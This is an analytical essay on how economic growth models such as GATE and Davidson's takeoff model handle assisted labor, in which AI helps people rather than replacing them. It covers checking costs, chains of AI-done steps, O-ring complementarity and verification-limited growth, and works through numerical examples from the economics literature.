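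Davidson describes the same trade in his 2023 summary. For example, an AI can generate many answers, evaluate them and submit the best. He cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to each math problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By his best guesses, when someone first trains AGI there will be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it, compared with tens of thousands of people working on software for the most advanced AI.

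Some of that computing power could make up for a smaller training run. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including this reduction in his model brings his best-guess dates forward by about five years. He ranks its size last among the seven most important inputs for takeoff speed.

How far extra runtime compute can replace training compute depends on how easy the answers are to check. GATE's limit comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which compares several methods, including repeated attempts, searching ahead in a board game and reasoning step by step. The gains were largest for repeated attempts at tasks where answers are easy to check, such as writing a computer program that has to pass automatic tests. For these tasks, a million times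 more runtime compute could replace a training run a thousand times larger. When answers are hard to check, extra runtime compute is useful only up to about 28 times more, which allows a training run ten times smaller.

GATE's default trade of 100,000 for 316 is close to the result for tasks whose answers are easy to check, but GATE applies it to every task. That may not be too generous for tasks with several steps of reasoning, where Villalobos and Atkinson think a combination of methods could save two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. But they expect very large gains from repeated attempts in only a few economically important tasks. For most language tasks, they suggest trading 10 to 100 times the runtime compute for one order of magnitude of training compute. These numbers may well be different now, since the evidence comes from models from 2023 and earlier. The importance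 of easy checking has probably changed less, because it depends more on the task than on the model.

Translation is a good example of a task whose results are slow to check. Suppose each attempt an AI makes at a page has an independent one in ten chance of being right. With 50 attempts, there is a better than 99 percent chance that at least one is right. Researchers who test AI on code and mathematics often report this kind of figure, called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. But the agency's translator still has to find a right one. If she needs ten minutes to check each draft, she will spend 100 minutes on average finding an acceptable one, when she could have translated the page herself in an hour.

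Attempts by the same AI also aren't independent, and more attempts can't supply a fact that the AI never learned. If the AI doesn't know that a German word has a special meaning in tax law, all 50 drafts may contain the same mistake, and an AI that compares them won't notice. Villalobos and Atkinson make a related exception in their estimate of the gains for language tasks, which leaves out tasks that require specific factual knowledge.

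For a growth model, it matters more whether the extra work uses computing power or human time. Retries use computing power, which the economy can keep adding. Each digital worker then needs more compute, but doubling the compute still doubles the number of pages produced. Checking uses human time, which hardly grows, so it remains a bottleneck. An AI that needs 100 attempts and no checking could therefore be far more valuable in the long run than one that gets nearly everything right the first time but needs a person to read the result. GATE can represent only the first kind of AI.

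### What the starting share measures

GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks already automated, a value Epoch AI says it chose so that runtime compute would be worth something at the beginning. If the starting share were zero, running AI would be worthless in the model until the end of the flat stretch, although people were clearly paying to use AI in 2025. Much of what they paid for was help with their own work, but GATE has no category for this, so the value has to come from automated tasks.

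*GATE* describes the calibration in a footnote. Epoch AI holds the other inputs at their usual values and looks for the starting share of automated tasks at which the model's compute spending, as a fraction of total output, matches today's actual spending. The appendix instead uses the rise in computing's share of world output to 0.1 percent by the 2000s, and reports that this implies an automated share of about 10 percent. As further evidence, it cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that the task content of production changed by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017, but that estimate isn't specific to computing.

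It may seem odd that spending of 0.1 percent should imply automation of 10 percent, but this follows from complementarity, which leaves plentiful things with a small share of spending. If the economy does q times as much of each automated task as of each human one, the fraction of all task spending that goes to compute is

f × q^ρ / (f × q^ρ + 1 − f)

When f is 10 percent and q is 1, compute's share of the output from labor tasks is also 10 percent. If f stays at 10 percent but ρ is −0.65 and q is 700, that share falls to about 0.16 percent. Labor tasks account for 65 percent of output in GATE, so compute would then account for about 0.1 percent of total output, the figure given in the appendix.

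Davidson's estimate from the size of the AI market was below 1 percent. His 2020 weights give almost no weight to tasks that computers took over decades ago, while GATE counts those tasks in full, however little they cost now. Similar evidence can therefore lead to estimates more than ten times apart. Neither calculation takes into account whether the computers replaced anyone.

By the 2000s, many of the chips sold went into desktop computers that people used to type letters or build spreadsheets. If half the spending was for this kind of help, the formula gives a starting share of about 5 percent instead of 10. The error can also grow as assistants become more popular. If spending doubled to 0.2 percent of output only because people bought AI help for work they still did themselves, and the price of computing didn't change, the formula would give about 18 percent. Epoch AI's figure for investment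 in computing at the start of 2025 is $200 billion a year, already close to 0.2 percent of world output, though some of that pays for training.

Davidson would reasonably count the spreadsheet's arithmetic as automated, but GATE's calibration would also count a translation agency's software bill as automation. This mistake probably has little effect on when GATE reaches full automation, because T is a separate input. It matters more for what the model implies about the present, because the calibration counts spending on AI assistants as evidence that AI has already replaced people.

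### Concessions and reviews

Epoch AI lists several limitations of *GATE*, including a "quite simplified" treatment of how people and AI complement each other, with a single value of ρ that never changes. It expects the real relationship to be richer and to change over time, and refers readers to work by Ide and Talamàs. It also acknowledges that tasks in the model differ only in how hard they are for AI. In the announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI adds that software without a body can't really replace people in every task, and says such limitations are why the model immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI.

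The concession about ρ only partly covers the translator's case, because ρ applies between tasks, and she and her software work together on a single task. Letting ρ vary over the years would not change GATE's rule for adding people and digital workers.

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who admires the model but calls its fixed treatment of complementarity a significant limitation. He notes that the constant-elasticity formula already makes people and machines complementary to some extent, but he worries that the relationship will change. For example, an AI that does routine work might at first make experienced professionals more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy, although he doesn't ask Epoch AI to add this to the current version.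 This is the closest his review comes to discussing assisted labor, and he doesn't mention the rule that makes AI useless below the threshold.

Golub also doubts that an economy can accumulate "digital workers", because users switch copies of an AI on and off as needed, while the algorithms and hardware accumulate. This is mostly a disagreement about terms, since N_i already depends on how much compute the planner assigns each year. His question about runtime compute is more substantial. In GATE, a larger training run reduces the runtime compute that hard tasks need, whereas companies usually charge the most per word for their largest models. Golub suggests that a larger model may need fewer steps to solve a problem, and asks for an explicit argument or references.

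Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticizes the model from nearly the opposite direction. In comments that Epoch AI published, he says he spent about three hours on the paper and skipped or skimmed some of it. He doesn't mention people who work with AI. He mainly objects that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions, which he thinks amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than any human. The definition of digital workers partly supports him. The model can count an AI that translates better than the best human translator only as a larger number of ordinary translators, and it doesn't count software that helps a human translate better as any digital workers.

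He also couldn't tell how the model accounts for AI speeding up research, which is understandable because research in the model depends only on money. He also asks whether including runtime compute affects the results. On the default settings it probably does, because it reduces the training run needed for each new task by a factor of about 316, or two and a half orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts the current trend at five orders of magnitude per decade, so the reduction equals about five years of growth at that pace, the same as in Davidson's model. The effect on GATE's dates is probably smaller, because its planner expands computing much faster than the trend.

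## Whether splitting work into smaller tasks captures assistance

A defender of the all-or-nothing threshold can reply that a translated page is too large a unit. Davidson's advice to think in terms of the lowest-level subtasks suggests this reply, which works equally well for GATE. People can divide any assisted task into steps, each done by either the AI or the person. Assistance is therefore full automation of some steps, and a fine enough task list counts it correctly. If this is right, the models can account for assisted labor with a longer list of tasks and don't need a separate term for it.

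### A report in ten steps

Suppose a clerk prepares a monthly sales report in ten steps of six minutes each. Software takes over four of them: fetching the figures, converting currencies, adding up totals and drawing charts. She still does the other six, which include asking a branch why its sales fell and deciding what to recommend. None of the steps affects how long another takes, and the software shows an error message whenever it fails.

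If the software never fails, her time per report falls from 60 minutes to 36, so she can prepare 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, times as many reports. An automated share of 0.4 describes this exactly. It also correctly implies that more computing power won't increase her output, because each report still has to wait for her to finish her six steps.

Splitting the work also captures help from software that sometimes fails. If the software fails one time in ten and she does the failed steps herself, a report takes 38.4 minutes on average. The modeler can then divide each of the four steps into cases the software can handle and cases it can't. This lowers the automated share to 0.36, which again equals the share of her time that she saves.

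The defense also requires that people move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, as they do by default in *GATE*. The clerk can do this easily, since she only has to turn to the next part of her report.

A report needs all ten steps, and extra charts can't make up for a missing recommendation. In a growth model with a single value of ρ, more of one step can partly make up for less of another. If the ten steps were a whole economy with Davidson's ρ of −0.5, unlimited computing power for the four automated steps could raise output to as much as 4.6 times its original level, although the clerk can't finish more than 1.67 times as many reports. A modeler can correct this by holding the proportions among the steps of a report constant and using ρ only between reports and other products. A finer task list therefore needs a more complicated formula, but this isn't a serious objection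 to the defense.

### Checking, switching and knowing the work

People may not always be able to divide work into steps like these. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who suspects that most people couldn't break their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating every task would automate the job. He thinks the task model seems plausible for other people's jobs because we don't know their details. His example is radiology, where he knows of no task that people do better than AI, yet the workforce keeps growing. That isn't strong evidence, since demand for scans may also be growing, or hospitals may need a doctor's signature. The defense also has problems with work that divides easily into steps.

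If the software's mistakes look just like correct results, the clerk has to check all four steps, at two minutes each, and redo the one in ten that is wrong. A report then takes 46.4 minutes (36 + 8 + 2.4). The software attempts the same four steps as before, but she saves only 23 percent of her time, instead of the 36 percent she saved when its errors were visible.

A model could count her checking by adding four steps to the task list and assigning them to her. She checks these results only because she uses the AI, so the steps weren't on the old list. Davidson's 2020 weights don't include them either, since nobody paid her to do them then. A formula with ρ below zero also gives zero output if nobody does a task that has any weight, so with these steps added, an economy that hadn't started using the software would produce nothing.

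The time she spends checking also depends on the software's error rate and on how many errors are acceptable, which is partly the firm's choice. If the software gets one figure in a thousand wrong, she might check a few in each report, but if it gets a third wrong, she has to check every one and redo many. The modeler would therefore have to change the weight of the checking steps with every new version of the software, which a fixed share doesn't allow. Where people already checked their own work, as the translator did, the old list includes a checking step but gives it the wrong amount of time.

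It can also be unclear whether the person or the AI did a step. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* cites the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who pointed out that when several inputs jointly produce something, their contributions are hard to separate. If an AI drafts a contract and a lawyer changes two clauses and signs it, it isn't obvious which of them wrote it, though clients and regulators will still want to hold someone responsible if the contract goes wrong.

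Handing work back and forth also takes time. A senior manager quoted by Silicon Continent rejected separating certain tasks from routine ones because it would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". If the AI does every other step of the clerk's report, the work changes hands nine times. At a minute each, these handoffs take up nine of the thirty minutes she would otherwise save. If the AI's five steps come one after another, the work changes hands at most twice. A list of steps without their order gives an automated share of 0.5 in both cases.

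A person may also need to have done one step to do the next one well. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. In Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell gives an example from programming. Suppose a programmer spends half her day writing code and half debugging it, and an AI takes over all the writing. If she is half as productive at debugging code she didn't write, the debugging takes all day and the AI saves her no time. Trammell says a paper by Shen and Tamkin found basically this.

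He generalizes the example in *Workflows and Automation*, where doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more. This gives some support to an all-or-nothing threshold, but for a whole workflow instead of a single step. Splitting the workflow into smaller tasks would make the forecast worse, since the automated share would rise early while output hardly changed.

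### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build checking into the production model itself. A firm makes its product in a fixed sequence of steps, all of them necessary. A worker can do a step manually, which takes time t_M. Alternatively, an AI attempts the step, and the worker spends time t_A prompting it and checking the result. They call this an augmented step. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and the worker tries again after every failure, she needs 1/q attempts on average. The expected human time is

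t_A/q

Say it takes the translator ten minutes to prompt the AI and check one page. If q is 0.8, an acceptable page takes her 12.5 minutes instead of 60. Her remaining human time, h, is her time with AI help divided by her time without it, which here is 0.21. If q is 0.1, she needs 100 minutes and would be faster translating the page herself. She breaks even when q equals t_A/t_M, which is 1/6 here.

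This describes assisted labor much better than either zero or one. It is still simplified, because it assumes that the worker notices every error and never repairs a bad draft by hand, though translators usually do. It also assumes that the AI costs the firm nothing per attempt, as with a flat subscription.

In this model, a step is automated only if nobody checks its output, and that happens only inside a "chain". The AI does several steps in a row, and the worker checks the last result. For example, an AI might fetch some data, analyze them and draft a report, while the data scientist reads only the report. For a chain of n steps, the expected human time is

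t_A/(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n)

where t_A is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step. Adding a step makes the whole attempt more likely to fail, but it doesn't add another check. This requires the data scientist to notice from the report alone that the AI fetched the wrong data, which seems optimistic. It also doesn't take her any longer to check a report when the AI has done more of the work. Demirer and colleagues say that they could add some checking time for each extra step without changing the mechanism, as long as it was less than the step would otherwise cost.

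The automated steps in a chain still take up human time indirectly. If the AI gets a hidden step right only half the time, the worker has to check twice as many final results. Under the subtask defense, that step would count as needing no human time, which is correct only if the AI always gets it right (q = 1).

Chains also make it hard to decide which steps to count. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a workflow has three steps (the times have no unit, but minutes will do):

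| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check once | Chance of success | Cheapest method for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | AI with checking, 4.4 |

The work takes 39 minutes by hand, or 35.4 if the firm chooses the best method for each step separately. But if the AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the last, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm gives step 2 to the AI even though a person is better at it, because a person doing step 2 would interrupt the run of AI steps that needs only one check. A modeler who asked whether AI is the faster way to do each step would count only step 3 as work for the AI.

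The order of the steps matters too. Another example has two steps that are hard for AI, like step 2 above, and two easier ones. Each easier step takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes to check if AI does it, and AI's success rate is 0.7. If hard and easy steps alternate, the firm doesn't use AI at all and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, they form a chain and the work takes 24.2 minutes. Both orders have the same task list, however finely the modeler divides the work.

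### How better AI lengthens the chain

Demirer and colleagues next take steps 2 and 3 from the table and let the AI improve. They describe its quality by a number α between 0 and 1. It succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. Their formulas give the following human times:

| AI quality (α) | Success on the hard step | Success on the easy step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time (minutes) |
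|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Almost 0% | 40% | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.80 | 9% | 80% | AI does the easy step, with checking | 11.0 |
| 0.85 | 17% | 85% | AI does the easy step, with checking | 10.7 |
| 0.90 | 31% | 90% | AI does the easy step, with checking | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | 95% | AI does both, with one check at the end | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% | AI does both, with one check at the end | 4.5 |

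The chain becomes worthwhile once α reaches about 0.92. Raising α from 0.85 to 0.90 saves about a quarter of a minute, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 saves three minutes.

The two arrangements take equally long at the exact threshold, so human time doesn't jump there. But the benefit of further progress jumps from about 0.05 minutes per percentage point of quality to about 1.3. Real firms also tend to reorganize late. If this firm kept the old arrangement until α reached 0.95, the work would still take 10.2 minutes, then fall to 7.4 when the firm formed the chain, without any change in the AI. Demirer and colleagues compare this to the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which had their full effect only after firms reorganized production around them.

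Counting the automated steps in this table gives odd results. At a quality of 0.90, no step is automated in their sense, although AI already saves a quarter of the human time. At 0.95, only the hard step is automated, even though the AI still gets it wrong 43 percent of the time. The AI is much better at the easy step, but that step doesn't count as automated because someone checks it.

The count of automated steps can also stay the same while human time falls. Suppose an AI does all ten steps of the clerk's report in one chain, and she needs two minutes to prompt it and check the result, repeating both if the chain fails. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, a report takes her 5.7 minutes on average, but if the probability is 0.99, it takes her only 2.2. Nine of the ten steps are automated in both cases.

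Over longer periods, firms in this model can also divide the work among people differently. Each extra task in a job raises the wage, because the worker needs more skills, but handing work from one job to another takes time. That is why a professor, rather than a lower-paid worker, wipes the board mid-lecture. AI could make jobs broader by reducing the skills they need, or narrower by making it easier to hand work over, and Demirer and colleagues don't predict which will happen. A growth model that treats every step as separate leaves out the time these hand-overs take.

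Demirer and colleagues show that, under some strong assumptions, many firms in the chaining model together behave like a constant-elasticity formula, the kind growth economists use. Its three separate inputs are manual labor, capital and "AI management labor", which is the work of checking AI output. But the weights depend on how firms have arranged their work, so a forecaster can't hold them constant while AI improves. The formula also has no separate input for computing power, which Davidson's model and GATE both need.

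### Evidence from AI use

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could help with, which ones people use it for, and in what order the steps occur. They started with O*NET, a US database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They assessed AI's abilities using human judgments of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. They took data on actual use from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, arrange them.

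The analysis also used a catalog of business processes, such as procurement and order management, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. Practitioners had recorded the order of these steps themselves. The catalog has no information about AI, so each step was given the labels of the most similar O*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4 percent count as done with AI, compared with 13 percent in O*NET.

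As the model predicts, steps done with AI tend to come one after another. The average run is very short, at 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, but still longer than in 1,000 random rearrangements.

In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 O*NET tasks, people were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one directly before or after. The difference falls to between 4 and 6 points after adjusting for the type of occupation or task. Using AI for a task two steps away makes almost no difference after the same adjustment.

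The evidence is mixed on whether people use AI less when the suitable steps are scattered. In the business processes, for a given share of suitable steps, a one standard deviation increase in scattering is associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In O*NET, the estimates range from −0.01 to −0.09 and aren't statistically different from zero. An earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), reported substantially lower AI use in occupations with scattered steps. Demirer and colleagues now suggest that the effect appears only where the order of steps is well measured. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the business processes cover a much narrower range of work than O*NET.

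These results are correlations, as Demirer and colleagues say. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the steps in the middle of a chain, because the tests count a step as done with AI whether or not a person is involved. The results are therefore decent evidence that AI use depends on neighboring steps, but they hardly test the formula t_A/q.

### When qualities multiply

The chaining model treats each step as either right or wrong, but in a lot of work it matters how well someone does each part. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of such work, named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together, so one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on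 the beat.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose the clerk does each of her ten steps with a quality of 0.95. The quality of the report is then 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. A machine takes over one step and does it slightly worse, at 0.90. If nothing else changes, the report's quality falls to 0.57. But if the time she saves lets her raise the other nine steps to 0.96, the report's quality rises to 0.62. The automated share is 0.1 either way, so the modeler can't tell from it whether the report became better or worse.

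Some evidence suggests that tasks affect each other like this even in simple jobs. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who took longer to collect payments when they scanned purchases faster. This supports the idea that workers put more effort into one task when a machine does the other.

Growth models with ρ below zero make tasks depend on each other, but only through their quantities. They assume that automated tasks are done well enough and that people don't do the remaining tasks any better when they have more time for them. In the O-ring model, the benefit of automating a task depends on how well people and machines do all the others. Automating two tasks together may be worthwhile when automating either one alone isn't, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if AI improves smoothly. Judging each task separately and then counting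 the ones AI could do would miss this.

The usual measures of how exposed a job is to AI add up tasks in this way. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these measures overstate how many people AI will displace when tasks are complementary. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans thinks this could happen if the remaining work determines the quality of the service and demand grows. Otherwise, the firm may just need fewer people.

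In growth forecasts, an automated share overstates AI's usefulness if it leaves out checking, but may understate the benefit if it leaves out the focus mechanism.

### When the defense holds

The subtask defense works if the time people spend on each output equals the time they used to spend on the steps they still do. The clerk meets this condition when her software's errors are visible, because the six steps she keeps still take her 36 minutes, as they did before. This condition requires mistakes to be obvious or a machine to catch them, as when a program fails an automatic test. Handing over the work must also take almost no time, and the person must be able to do the remaining steps as quickly and as well as before without having done the others.

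Much clerical work, such as fetching figures or filling in standard forms, probably comes close to splitting cleanly into steps done by AI and steps done by people. Translation and legal drafting mostly don't, because so much of the remaining work is reading what the AI wrote. A modeler could still choose an automated share that matches the time a translator saves, but would have to find that number by timing the translator's work rather than counting the steps AI has taken over. The number would also change whenever the AI became more reliable.

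## Growth models that treat assistance as a matter of degree

Some economists include the time that workers save by using AI in their forecasts. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) takes its estimates of cost savings from trials of people working with AI. These estimates measure how much cheaper the work became, regardless of whether the person or the AI did the drafting or the correcting. Other models make the saving depend on how accurate the AI is, whether it can work alone, or how much of its output people can check.

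### Savings measured on assisted workers

Acemoglu estimates the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that produce it. His formula is short:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The share is weighted by economic value. The translator's software saves 58 percent of her time on each page. If her pay is 60 percent of what a page costs the agency, the page becomes 35 percent cheaper. If translation made up 0.1 percent of the economy, the whole economy would gain 0.035 percent. (Only the first saving comes from the earlier example. The other inputs are made up.)

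Measuring the time AI saves accounts for assisted labor better than counting each task as zero or one. The measured saving subtracts the time people spent prompting and correcting the AI, as long as the trial recorded that time, and nobody has to decide whether an assisted task counts as automated.

According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024) question some of his empirical choices and estimate 0.7 points.

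The result is small mainly because it is one fraction multiplied by another. For example, a cost saving of 15 percent on 5 percent of the economy gives 0.75 percent, or about 0.075 points a year for ten years. A saving of 35 percent on 20 percent of the economy gives 7 percent, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's figure. The two sides can therefore disagree greatly even if both accept the multiplication.

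The small share of tasks matters more here than the decision to count assistance. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, fully automating 6 percent of tasks and running unlimited AI on them would raise output by only 9 percent. Acemoglu's formula also leaves out feedback from cheaper research to better AI, and a trial measures the saving only for the AI used in it. This approach is reasonable for a ten-year forecast of modest change, but less so for a takeoff, in which the share and the saving would both rise quickly.

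### Choosing how accurate the AI should be

The saving becomes something a firm chooses in the model of Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. The firm can pay for a more accurate AI, which leaves less work for people, or accept a cheaper one and have people do more. It picks the accuracy that minimizes

total cost = [(1 − δ) + δ(1 − r)] × labor cost by hand + AI cost

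δ is the fraction of the task that this kind of AI could do in principle, and r is the fraction of human time it saves within that part. The remaining human time, h, is therefore 1 − δr. If δ is 0.8 and r is 0.75, people still spend 40 percent as long on the task as before. Full automation means r = 1, although people continue to do the part outside δ.

To get from accuracy to human time, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They treat a task as a set of choices between possible answers, and assume that human time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to remove:

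r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone starts, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has finished, and H_req is the uncertainty that is acceptable at the end. The ratio, r, can't go above 1. For example, if a scan could show any of eight equally likely conditions, finding the right one takes three yes-or-no questions. If the final answer has to be certain and the AI narrows the list to two, one question remains and r is two thirds.

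Decent evidence links uncertainty to how long quick decisions take. Psychologists in the 1950s found that reaction times rise linearly with entropy, and later work found related patterns in reading. These findings are much weaker evidence for the same link in a radiologist's working day.

In the formula, the radiologist also starts exactly where the AI stopped. She chooses between the two conditions on the short list and spends no time checking whether the AI was right to drop the other six. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which giving radiologists AI predictions didn't always make their diagnoses more accurate. So r probably overstates the saving wherever people have to check the AI's work.

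The cost side is based on experiments with image recognition. Li and colleagues took a vision model that already recognized 500 kinds of object and trained it further on new ones. They varied the number of possible answers from 2 to 500, the training data from 13 to 1,300 images per answer, and the model's size from about 7,000 to 88 million parameters. This gave 80 combinations and 4,000 observations. They then fitted a curve to the observations, relating the remaining uncertainty to data, training steps and model size.

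The curve shows how much harder the last part of the work is. The medium setup below uses 4 times as many images as the small one, 5 times as many training steps and 20 times as many parameters:

| Possible answers | Human time saved, small setup | Human time saved, medium setup | Effect of 1% more of every input, small setup | Effect of 1% more of every input, medium setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
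| 2 | 80% | 91% | +0.10% | +0.04% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% | +0.85% | +0.16% |

The last two columns give the relative increase in time saved. For the simple task, the small setup saves four fifths of the time, and a far more expensive one adds only 11 percentage points. A firm may well choose the small setup and pay people to do the remaining work.

The experiments are weaker evidence about what happens near perfection. In curves of this type, one constant usually represents the errors that no amount of training removes. Here the estimate of that constant is negative, though imprecise, so the fitted curve would reach perfect certainty with a finite amount of training. Li and colleagues warn against using the curve far outside the range they tested.

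They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting baggage. A survey of 3,778 people with knowledge of the jobs supplied the error rates that employers now accept. GPT-4o estimated how many decisions each task involves, and five researchers checked its estimates. If every firm has to build its own AI, automation saves 10.8 percent of the pay for the work AI could do in principle, with 8.4 points coming from partly automated tasks and 2.4 from fully automated ones. More than 99.99 percent of firms adopt nothing, because only very large ones can recover the fixed cost.

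If one AI serves everybody who does the same task, the result reverses, with full automation covering 95.8 percent of that pay and partial automation only about 4 percent. Even so, the saving is less than 4 percent of all US labor pay, because most work isn't visual.

This is in tension with the claim by Li and colleagues that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that Fleming, a coauthor, called partial automation "pervasive" at a conference. In the model, it is pervasive mostly among firms that pay for their own system. Li and colleagues describe the economy-wide case as an upper bound, and say that specialized AI services for particular industries generally don't exist yet. But companies already sell general-purpose AI by the use to anyone, and even sharing within narrow industry groups raises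 the total saving to 96.7 percent. Where industry groups do choose partial automation, the AI does 93 percent of the visual work on average. An all-or-nothing threshold might therefore be a fairly good approximation for visual tasks with a shared AI.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, ask how the effects of AI depend on whether it can do a job by itself. In their model, people differ only in knowledge, z, which is the fraction of problems they can solve. Someone drafting a contract, for example, runs into a problem of unknown difficulty. If she can't solve it, she can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request uses up a fraction c of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support

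n = 1 / (c × (1 − z))

workers. If c is one half and the workers can solve half of their problems, a solver supports 4 of them. If they can solve nine in ten, she supports 20.

Ide and Talamàs model AI as a supply of identical agents with knowledge z_AI. Autonomous agents can do work themselves or act as solvers for others. Non-autonomous agents can only give advice, so a person still has to do the work. This distinction is close to the one between automated tasks and assisted labor, and Ide and Talamàs explore it for an economy with more computing power than people can use.

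They don't calibrate the model to data, and call that a job for future research. But their formulas are easy to apply to an AI that can solve 90 percent of problems. The numbers below assume that c is one half and that knowledge is spread evenly across the population. One unit is the output of one solved problem, and every job takes a person's full time:

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person | Output from one more AI agent |
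|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | None |
| AI that can only advise | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0 |
| AI that can work alone | 0.45 | 2.00 | 0.9 |

In a model where some computing power is always idle, competition drives the price of AI advice to zero. This greatly benefits people who know little. Someone who could solve no problems alone can now solve nine in ten and keep the proceeds. The most knowledgeable person is worse off because fewer people need her help.

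When AI can work alone, its time is no longer free, since any agent could be producing 0.9 units instead of giving advice. The least knowledgeable person has to pay for that. The most knowledgeable person can supervise 20 agents and solve the tenth problem whenever they get stuck. Together they produce 20 units instead of 18, and she keeps the difference. (A weaker autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable worse off than they were without any AI.)

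Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, but the last column matters most for a growth forecast. Each additional agent that can work alone adds 0.9 units, however many there are already, because the model assumes that work never runs out. An additional adviser adds nothing once everyone has one. GATE's equation for automated tasks has the same constant gain from each additional agent, but none of its equations includes the limit on advisers.

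The solver can supervise 20 agents only because the AI recognizes when it is stuck. In the model, the AI either solves a problem or passes it up to her, so she sees only one problem in ten. If the AI's mistakes looked like correct answers, she would have to examine all ten. Spending the same time on each problem, she could then support only 2 agents, and would raise their output from 1.8 units to 2. That gain of 0.2 units is less than the whole unit she could produce by working alone. The AI's usefulness to an expert therefore depends on whether it recognizes its failures, as well as on its success rate.

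Ide and Talamàs find some support for both halves of the model. In a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), an AI assistant made less skilled agents much more productive but hardly affected experienced ones. Berger and colleagues (2024) found that job advertisements for office work requiring little knowledge fell after the release of ChatGPT, while those for executives rose, which fits autonomous AI better. The first study is a closer test because advertisements could have changed for many other reasons.

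Most AI products lie between these extremes. Legal software, for example, may review documents by itself but can't argue in court. Ide and Talamàs suggest that results for the real economy will fall between their two cases, depending on the average autonomy of AI across sectors. Their model has no setting for partly autonomous AI.

### When checking limits output

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put checking at the center of a growth model. They argue that the cost of producing work with AI is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, so verification will increasingly hold back growth. In their model, the economy's effective labor is

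L_E = (S × T_nm)^(1−α) × (T_m + s_v × L_a)^α

The first bracket represents people's steering and checking in areas where no test or metric can do this. It multiplies their experience, S, by the time they spend, T_nm. The second bracket represents work with measurable results. People spend time T_m on it, and AI agents add an amount L_a, which grows in proportion to computing power. Only the verifiable share, s_v, of the agents' work counts.

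A task belongs to that share if it passes two tests. An AI has to do it for less than a person's wage, and checking the result has to cost less than the firm is willing to pay. For the second test, Catalini and colleagues use

cost of checking = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether a result was right. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but an investor may need years to learn whether a start-up was worth funding. The formula includes this wait because someone is liable for the result in the meantime. An expert with twice the experience can check the result at half the cost if she charges the same rate, but doubling her rate would cancel the saving.

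This explains well why people adopted chatbots and short pieces of AI-written code so early, since they can verify both in seconds. It fits the translator less well, because most of the translator's effort goes into active reading and little time is spent waiting. Catalini and colleagues don't give measured values for these cost curves, so a forecaster can't use the formula to predict when any particular task will pass.

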